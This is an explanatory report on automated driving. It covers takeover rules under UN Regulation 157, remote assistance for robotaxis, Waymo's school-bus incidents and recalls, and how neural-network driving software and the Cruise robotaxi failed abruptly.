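Those are opinions, not measurements of takeover times or crashes, and the participants were all under 40. Lower trust might make someone a better supervisor for a while, but that would be little help at Level 3, where the car is designed to be used without supervision. A takeover request protects people only from problems that the car detects. For other problems, safety depends on the car's own driving and on the user noticing faults that even an inattentive person would feel, such as a burst tyre.

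### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The main international rules for Level 3 cars cover automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads, where a barrier or similar separation divides opposing traffic and the law bans pedestrians and cyclists. The first version, which has 57 parties, took effect in January 2021 and limited the system to 60 km/h (United Nations, 2020). The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), allows up to 130 km/h. A car that exceeds 60 km/h under automation must be able to change lanes by itself while coming to a safe stop.

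The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and may slow down. The sequence below assumes that the driver does nothing and the car holds 130 km/h.

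| Time since the demand | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, and shuts off entertainment on its own screens | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning and adds something the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre with hazard lights on | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Reaches a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

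The distances are calculated from the speed. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. The last row assumes the strongest braking that the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre, and the car would need more road if it braked more gently. After a severe fault, the car may begin stopping at once, without giving the driver 10 seconds.

Ten seconds is more than most drivers in laboratory studies had. But the more important protection is that the car is not allowed to rely on the driver to prevent a crash. It must be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any operating speed, and brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. A car that met these rules would have braked for the wreck in Gold's simulator whether or not the driver took the wheel.

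The regulation also deals with drivers who cannot respond. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the previous 30 seconds. If it has not, it sounds a warning and issues a transition demand within 15 seconds. A car that used all of this time and then waited the minimum 10 seconds before starting to stop could travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, after the sleeping driver's last sign of alertness. It would still be driving itself competently for most of that distance, unless a failure occurred while the driver was asleep.

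The rules also partly account for the fact that a driver can hold the wheel before she understands what is happening on the road. During a takeover demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the automation off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because she is looking ahead or at the mirrors. The rules are weaker on handheld devices, the distraction that slows people most, because the car can blank its own screen but not the driver's phone.

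### Two seconds in a Xiaomi SU7

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, killing the three people in it. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system, not Level 3, so the driver had to watch the road throughout and the car was not required to provide a 10-second handover.

Roadworks had closed the lane and diverted traffic to the opposite carriageway. Xiaomi published a log a few days later:

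| Time | Event in Xiaomi's log |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver switches the system on |
| 22:28:17 | Car warns of mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Car warns that the driver's hands are off the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Car, travelling at 116 km/h, warns of an obstacle and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 | Speed is 105 km/h, brake pedal at 38% |
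| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier; last confirmed speed about 97 km/h |

The driver was quick by the standards of the experiments. The log shows a first input about a second after the warning, well ahead of the average in Gold's 5-second group. But at 116 km/h, a car needs about 65 metres to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s² from the first instant, and it covers about that distance in 2 seconds. Nobody could have stopped in time if the barrier was 2 seconds away, but a driver who braked fully within a second might have if it was 4 seconds away. The log's timestamps, which come from the manufacturer, are in whole seconds, which is too coarse to show which was the case.

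In a simulator experiment summarised by iMotions, a company that sells research software, participants were watching a video when the car asked them to take over and deal with a road hazard. Few did so safely with 2 seconds' notice, but most did with 5 or 8 seconds.

An attentive driver might have seen the roadworks before the car did. But the crash also illustrates how little a late warning can help. Xiaomi said the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to objects such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers, so this last layer of protection may not have helped either. Regulation 157 would not allow a Level 3 car to operate at a speed from which it could not stop for a blocked lane.

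### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

Supporters of Level 3 can point to that difference. The car drives itself only on certain roads, often only at low speed, and has to stop itself if nobody responds. The manufacturer has also built it to cope when the user looks away, so Level 3 permits something that Level 2 drivers do even though they shouldn't.

Google's driverless-car project, now Waymo, abandoned a system that handed control back to drivers. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that it did so after filming test users napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. Those users were supposed to be watching the road, so the footage is better evidence against Level 2 than against Level 3. But it does suggest that some people will be asleep when the car asks them to take over.

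A more general argument for skipping Level 3 is that a car that can always bring itself to a safe stop hardly needs a human fallback and is close to Level 4, while a car that cannot will need the human most when the human is least prepared. Regulation 157 falls between these cases, because it requires the car to stop but accepts a stop in a live motorway lane if the car can reach nowhere better. The driver's job is to make such stops rare. If a car issued one request every 100 km and 98% of drivers responded within 10 seconds, it would stop itself once every 5,000 km on average. Whether that is tolerable depends on where it stops and how fast the traffic behind is moving.

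The experiments support a limited version of Level 3. Most awake drivers can take over within 10 seconds when they don't have to swerve around anything, and a car in a 50 km/h traffic jam can stop in its lane with little danger. Stopping in lane at 130 km/h is much more dangerous, and no experiment has shown how many owners would sleep through the request. The argument for skipping Level 3 is therefore much stronger for fast motorway driving than for traffic jams.

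The traffic-jam version has struggled commercially. Honda leased 100 Level 3 Legend saloons in Japan from 2021 and then ended production of the model. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, for use at up to 60 km/h and later 95 km/h, and also offered it in California and Nevada. It left the system out of the revised S-Class in January 2026, after weak demand and high costs. BMW had offered a 60 km/h system on the 7 Series in Germany since 2024 but would drop it from the updated car, according to press reports in early 2026. Both companies shifted their focus to Level 2 systems that work on more roads. Stellantis had already shelved its Level 3 system before putting it on sale.

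China has cautiously moved in the other direction. In December 2025 its industry ministry gave the first Level 3 permits to a Changan saloon, for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and to an Arcfox saloon, for expressways in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. The permits came before the mandatory national standard and covered fleets run by named operators, not cars for private buyers. In the United States, General Motors has announced a motorway system that lets drivers look away from the road, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028.

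## What can a remote human do for a driverless car?

The people on call for a driverless taxi work in an office, sometimes on another continent. Most can give only remote assistance, which leaves the steering and braking to the car's software.

Much of what is publicly known about this work comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a letter from a driverless-truck company, compares the company's assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The companies were answering a sceptical senator and had an interest in playing down how much their vehicles need people, so the letters are better evidence of how the companies design the job than of how well people do it.

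### One request from start to finish

Waymo's software sends a request from the car when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, even if it could confidently continue alone, according to the company's letter to Markey. The question may be as simple as whether the cabin is clean or as complicated as how to get around an obstacle. A matching system then sends the request to an available assistant whom Waymo has certified for that type of question.

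Assistants at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up and see what it plans to do next. Motional, another robotaxi developer, gives its assistants access to the exterior cameras and sensors but no view of the cabin.

Some requests need only a yes or no. In others, the assistant approves the vehicle's plan or suggests a different one. In an example from Motional, a vehicle meets unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area, stops, and sends the assistant a description of the situation with a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past the blockage.

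The software then checks the suggestion against its current sensor data and can reject it. In a video Waymo published in 2024, an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that path. When the road clears, the car reverses to make space, the assistant proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so.

The whole exchange usually takes seconds, and Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of its cars' requests for help before anyone answers. If no answer comes, the vehicle has to handle the situation on its own. An Aurora truck, for example, would pull off the motorway. Motional may send someone out to a vehicle that its remote assistants can't free.

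Remote assistants are on call, but they are briefly in the loop while a stopped vehicle waits for their approval. At May Mobility, a shuttle and robotaxi company, assistants approve manoeuvres that the company has not cleared in advance. No remote assistant can prevent an imminent crash. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car reaches her in about a second, before an assistant could read a question.

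### Why remote driving is harder

In remote driving, any delay on the communications link becomes part of the control loop. The table shows how far a car travels during a one-way delay.

| One-way delay | At 16 km/h (10 mph) | At 50 km/h | At 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 0.7 m | 2.1 m | 4.6 m |
| 250 ms | 1.1 m | 3.5 m | 7.6 m |
| 500 ms | 2.2 m | 6.9 m | 15.3 m |

A remote driver sees the video late, and the driver's commands then take time to reach the car. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 7 metres before responding to an event, even if the driver reacted instantly.

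Delay also makes steering less stable. A remote driver who sees the car drifting left steers right, sees no change for half a second, and steers further right. By the time the video shows the car responding, the car has swung too far and needs another correction. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The report adds that neither researchers nor federal regulators have identified a similar limit for remote assistance.

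If the video freezes, the remote driver cannot see the road and the car has to stop without help. A remotely driven car therefore needs an onboard fallback. A remotely assisted car needs one too, but it was already driving itself when the link failed, so nobody has to hand control back to it.

Remote driving also involves two handovers. Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described an operator who receives a notification, assesses the scene and sends driving commands, while the vehicle monitors them and can intervene. The operator then guides the vehicle back to a safe state, asks it to resume driving, and watches until they disconnect. One expert said remote driving would be profitable only if operators used their waiting time for other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. Companies therefore have a financial reason to divide an operator's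 attention just before the operator has to drive.

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its remote staff may drive, as a last resort, to move a vehicle out of a bad position. They can take control only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph. At 10 mph, a vehicle travels about a metre during a 250-millisecond delay, which makes the speed limit the most important safeguard in the design.

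Waymo says it has never used remote driving. However, it has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a car stopped beside a motorway shoulder to creep out of the traffic lane at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle. According to its February letter, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo treats the tool as separate from remote driving, but the difference is small when a person decides that a stationary car should move.

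### What the companies have disclosed

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to news reports in early 2026 such as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), which drew on the company's letter of 17 February. About half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. A specialist team that responds to collisions and deals with the police works only in the United States. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

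| Company | May remote staff drive? | Where they work | Disclosed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Median 150 ms (US) or 250 ms (abroad) |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Austin and Palo Alto | None given |
| Zoox | No | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | No | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back |
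| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | No | Pittsburgh and Coppell, Texas | None given |

The table combines figures from the companies' letters with figures they later gave Markey's staff. The delays are not strictly comparable, because some are medians or typical values and others are worst cases.

Waymo's figures work out at roughly one assistant for every 43 vehicles, though the vehicles are not all on the road at once. Seventy assistants on duty at all times supply 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Even without breaks, the assistants could spend an average of no more than about 1 minute 46 seconds on each trip. If the staffing figure is right, people cannot be remotely driving the cars for most of the journey.

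Markey's office reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often a trip depends on a human answer, so the frequency is still unknown. Waymo objected that a count of requests would be misleading because its software resolves most of them without help. That objection is fair, but Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, and Waymo called that figure confidential too. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These are shares of the total, so they don't show whether requests have become rarer overall.

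Averages also hide surges, such as the one that overloaded Waymo's remote staff during a San Francisco blackout. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary.

The companies told Markey about their assistants' working hours, but none said how many requests an assistant answers in an hour, which would be a better measure of workload. May Mobility's assistants take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Waymo's shifts typically last nine hours, and it measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time.

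Tesla did not give the size of its remote staff either. Its fleet was far smaller than Waymo's, with 59 robotaxis in three Texas cities in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). Markey did not write to Baidu, which runs a large driverless-taxi service in China and does not appear to have published comparable figures on staffing or delay.

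Markey's staff criticise Waymo for using assistants overseas, partly because of the longer delay. An extra 100 milliseconds would matter for remote driving, but it adds little to an exchange that takes several seconds. Their objection about driving licences is stronger. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need a Philippine licence but not an American one. Waymo trains them in the road rules where its cars operate, but they may never have driven under those rules.

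### Answering a question cold

A remote assistant doesn't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, as a Level 2 driver does, so her vigilance has less opportunity to decline. But she hasn't seen what happened in the minute before the request, so she may not know that the van ahead has just reversed, or that a child ran behind a parked car. She has to work out the scene from a screen, usually within seconds, and may then get a request from another vehicle in another city.

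*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes the difficulty as a problem of situation awareness. A remote operator perceives the scene only through sensors, a data link and a display, each of which can lose detail or add delay. She cannot understand or anticipate what she has not perceived. The paper cites 2001 research in which remote observers relying on video did poorly at identifying objects and keeping their bearings.

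People need time to understand a traffic scene, even when the picture is perfect. In a 2017 experiment, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judge their speeds. People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

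The experiment concerned drivers who must take back control. A remote assistant who only has to say whether a bag is empty needs to know much less about the traffic, but suggesting a path through moving vehicles is closer to the experimental task. This supports Waymo's decision to leave moving traffic to the car's software, which has been tracking it all along. That decision does not protect against an assistant's mistakes when the assistant has to identify something the software cannot.

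### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers approaching from either direction on an undivided road must stop for a school bus that has its red lights on to load or unload children. Waymo's cars began breaking rules like this in September 2025, after a software update.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The software already had a feature to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The update changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, it could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and make the car drive on to clear the road.

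A news report that a Waymo had passed a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month and installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions related to the fault.

The Austin school district counted 19 incidents. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five incidents came after 5 November, when Waymo had written to reassure it about software updates. The rollout took until 17 November, so the cars in some of those incidents may not have had the fix yet.

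The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Topka asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo would comply, in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). Waymo refused, and according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, when every affected car already had the new software.

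The next failure came from a person. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident from video. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

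A Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car overtook it and passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers had broken the same law, which the Waymo had obeyed until the assistant gave it the wrong answer.

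The recall could not have prevented this. The November fix stopped the software from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait. In January, the car did wait, but then acted on a wrong answer.

Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Those assurances are more plausible for suggested paths than for answers to factual questions. A car can reject a path when its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less reason to reject an answer, because it sends the question when its software is uncertain. If the lane past the bus was empty, collision checks would not have flagged a problem.

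Markey's staff also ask whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a delay had made the picture out of date. The assistant worked in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the error. A delay of a fraction of a second is also an unlikely cause, since the stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the mistake. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. The mistaken "no" sent the empty car past children boarding a bus, whereas a mistaken "yes" would only have made it wait briefly. An operator could require a second opinion before any answer that tells a car it need not stop, although two assistants looking at the same poor picture might make the same mistake.

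The public learned of the remote assistant's answer from the NTSB in March. In a letter to Markey two weeks earlier, Waymo had declined, citing confidentiality, to list any crashes, disengagements or near misses that remote assistance had contributed to.

The NTSB is also examining a later incident, from 14 January, which involved a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

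On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced that it was reviewing whether the recall had worked, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, including whether wrong answers from remote staff contributed to any besides the one on East Oltorf Street.

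## Why does driving automation fail abruptly, and how does one error lead to the next?

The Waymo on East Oltorf Street waited correctly for the school bus, then drove past it because a person gave a wrong answer. Driving software can fail in the same way with no person involved, when one part produces a wrong output and other parts that are working correctly rely on it.

### Why performance drops suddenly

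Most driving software relies on neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Engineers feed a network recorded scenes and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the right answers. The network becomes accurate on scenes that resemble the recordings. It also produces outputs for unfamiliar scenes, but its training doesn't ensure that those outputs are correct.

Some situations are missing from the recordings because they are rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, such as a runaway horse or a mattress falling off a lorry, and each happens once in 100 million km. A fleet would then meet one every 10,000 km on average. After 100 million km of recording, it would still have missed about 37% of the kinds, so it would meet a new one roughly every 27,000 km.

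Other situations are common, but the conditions differ from those in training. A network trained on millions of examples of lane lines may have had none with the lines under slush, or at roadworks where vehicles must follow cones instead of the painted lines. Engineers call this distribution shift, because the mix of scenes on the road differs from the mix in the training data.

The network may also assign a high probability to a wrong category. Suppose it has only three categories (car, pedestrian and cyclist) and the camera picks up a sofa. It gives each category a raw score, say 6, 1 and 0. The usual formula raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total, so "car" gets 403 ÷ (403 + 2.7 + 1), or 99%. That figure measures only how well "car" fits compared with the other two categories, so it can be high even when none of them fits. Designers can add an "unknown"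 category, but they still have to decide how unusual an object must be to go into it.

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) lists related problems from earlier research. Two training runs on the same data can produce networks that behave differently, and a network's measured error rate may not reliably predict its performance on the road.

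Rules can turn a small error into a large one. A programmer might program the car to stay where it is after a frontal collision and pull over after a minor side collision. Both rules are reasonable if the car identifies the collision correctly, but if it misjudges the point of impact by half a metre, it may do the opposite of what it should. A slight change in the evidence can switch the car's action from stopping to going, which is one reason driving automation fails abruptly instead of getting gradually worse.

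### How an error passes through the software

In a modular system, perception software detects and locates objects, prediction software estimates where they will move, planning software chooses a path, and control software operates the steering and brakes. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that engineers can trace an error to the module where it began, but that errors also carry forward into later modules and accumulate.

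Suppose the perception module misclassifies a cyclist waiting at the kerb as a post. The prediction module then forecasts no movement, the planning module leaves half a metre of clearance, and the control module follows the planned path exactly. If the cyclist sets off, the car hits her, even though the other three modules worked as designed. Testing the planning module alone might never reveal the danger, because testers usually give it correct descriptions of the scene. Errors can also carry over from one moment to the next, as in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

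End-to-end learning is meant to avoid these hand-offs. One network takes in sensor data and produces steering and speed commands, or a path for the car to follow, and engineers train the whole network to drive well. It can therefore learn to keep details that a modular system would discard, such as the cyclist's foot on the pedal. However, engineers find it harder to work out why the car did something. Some developers compromise by keeping separate modules but training them together, with planning as the shared goal.

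End-to-end learning reduces information loss and the number of hand-written rules that depend on a correct label. It doesn't supply missing training examples or prevent distribution shift, and the network can still give wrong outputs with high confidence.

Driving automation that learns by copying human drivers can also have trouble recovering from its own errors. Good drivers rarely drift towards a kerb, so recordings of them contain few recoveries. A small steering error can put the car in a position that the recordings rarely cover, where the network is more likely to make another error. Suppose a drive has 100 steps, and the network has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a first mistake at each step. If it always recovers immediately, it makes 0.01 mistakes per drive on average. If it never recovers, and every later step is also wrong, it makes about 0.5, or 50 times as many. Training in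 simulation helps because the network can practise recovering from its own mistakes.

Researchers have recently tried to give such networks some general reasoning ability. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from Nvidia, describes a model that produces a written explanation along with its planned path. It reports up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version that produced only the path. The gain is real, but it doesn't show that the model can handle every situation missing from its training.

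### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car with nobody inside hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

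The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. They set off when it turned green, and the woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened | What the robotaxi's software did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Woman enters the crosswalk | Soon predicts that she will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
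| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | Accelerates through 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | Does not consider that the Nissan might hit her |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Holds its speed at about 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | Nissan carries her forward | Loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Speeds up slightly |
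| −0.25 | She lies in the robotaxi's path | Commands braking and steering because something occupies the lane |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops with her underneath | Prepares to pull over |
| 1.83 | Robotaxi moves off and drags her | Carries out the pull-over |
| 5.8 | Her body impedes a wheel | Detects mismatched wheel speeds and begins to stop |
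| 8.8 | Robotaxi comes to rest | Remains stopped |

The software had made a poor choice before anything hit the pedestrian. It accelerated the car while she was in its lane because it correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The extra speed left less time to respond when her crossing went wrong.

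The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could have ended in a collision. But it used those predictions only to check whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's. It did not check for a collision in the next lane, although one could throw a person into the robotaxi's lane.

The robotaxi would probably have stopped before reaching the woman if it had braked when the Nissan hit her, but Cruise's software was not designed to treat that collision as a reason to brake. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have stopped in time if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when she landed in its lane. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision.

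The worst error came after the impact. The robotaxi's software used its record of nearby objects from the moment before to work out where the car had been hit. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. So the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and registered a side collision. Cruise's rules classed side collisions as less severe than frontal ones, so the car began a minimal risk manoeuvre to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

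The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map had a mislabelled lane edge, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The software had also misidentified the point of impact, and the car kept moving only because of both errors. It would have made an emergency stop if the software had located the impact correctly, and with a correct map the software should have accepted the car's position.

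At this stage the software had the wrong location for the woman, and better labelling would not have helped. Exponent found that the collision rules treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person, so it made no difference that the software kept losing the label "pedestrian".

Exponent found no hardware or software fault. The braking system worked, the collision rules triggered the response that Cruise had specified for a side impact, and the planner searched for a permitted place to stop. Koopman calls this kind of failure a functional insufficiency, meaning that the design is inadequate for the situation even though nothing has broken. A spare computer running the same software would probably have responded the same way.

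A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. Otherwise, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet in search of a place to pull over.

### What the remote staff knew

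Cruise's remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, connected to the robotaxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. The car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving off, without requesting human approval.

A Cruise employee interviewed the assistants about ten days later. One had seen the woman land on the bonnet and had heard bumps, and another had seen the car pulling over. Neither spoke to Quinn Emanuel. Koopman infers that the team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The interview notes show that the team knew about the collision and the car's later movement, but not whether they understood that she was under the car while it moved.

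That knowledge did not reach the people managing the response. Cruise first graded the crash as minor because Remote Assistance had described it that way, and raised the grade about two hours later. Koopman found no indication that the company called emergency services, although a bystander did within about two minutes. When rescuers arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the remote assistants to keep the car still.

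A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin on the road behind the car. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee, as opposed to a contractor, understood that night that the car had dragged her. At 3:45 a.m., after examining data from the assistance centre, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with her underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise first briefed its state and federal safety regulators later that day, but nobody pointed it out in those briefings. Cruise staff tried to play a video that showed it, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

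### Where a person in the car might have intervened

A person in the driver's seat would probably have stopped the sequence of errors just after the first impact. This is an inference from the timings, and nobody has tested it.

A human supervisor would probably not have prevented the impact itself. Exponent estimated that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and that braking would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The robotaxi hit the woman 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Koopman, however, thinks a supervisor might have slowed the car earlier, on seeing a pedestrian stranded in traffic.

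After the impact, a supervisor would only have had to keep the car still. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. A supervisor's job differs slightly from a driver's, because the car would have moved off by itself unless she was already pressing the brake. An attentive supervisor probably would have been pressing it, because 4.7 seconds passed between the Nissan's collision and the start of the dragging. Even someone who noticed nothing until the bump and took 3 seconds to respond would have braked about a second after the car moved off.

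A supervisor in the car could have been looking at a phone, as the operator in Tempe was. But the Tempe operator got no useful alert before the impact, whereas even someone looking down can feel the jolt of running over a person. A supervisor would therefore probably have prevented most of the dragging, and perhaps all of it.

A remote assistant could have done the same if the car had stayed still until she answered. Koopman's companion paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), identifies this and keeping a safety driver as more cautious approaches that could have avoided the dragging. Waiting has little downside after a collision with a pedestrian, even if the car blocks a lane.

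### Floodwater and a police officer's hand

Later failures show that the problem extends beyond one company's software. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo entered a flooded road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas. Floodwater from Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the city on 4 April.

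A Waymo car on a faster road might slow down for standing water but not stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). This suggests that the cars detected the water but misjudged the danger, as some human drivers do. A shallow puddle and a deep flood can have much the same surface, so the car has to use other clues, such as a half-submerged signpost or a creek beside the road.

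Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, making its cars less likely to encounter a flood. When it recalled 3,791 vehicles, it was still developing a full remedy for how they handle floods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

A crash on 8 May was closer to the Cruise case, because in both the software lost track of something important once the car's sensors lost a clear view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a report on a car-enthusiast site, summarises Waymo's account. An officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there and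 the instruction still applied.

Fixing such failures one at a time can be hard, as Waymo's problems with closed motorway lanes show. Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November 2026. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but within days three cars entered lanes coned off by construction crews (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo then stopped all motorway trips until it was confident that its cars could handle closures.

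### Is brittleness inherent?

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy pilot who has advised NHTSA, argues that abrupt failure is inherent in present methods. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she writes that machine learning works from the bottom up, matching sensor data to patterns in past data. People also reason from the top down, using general knowledge to guess sensibly about something they have never seen. A driver who has never met a flooded underpass still knows that water can be deep and that cars can float. In her view, more data adds patterns but doesn't supply top-down reasoning, and this gap matters most when the situation is most uncertain.

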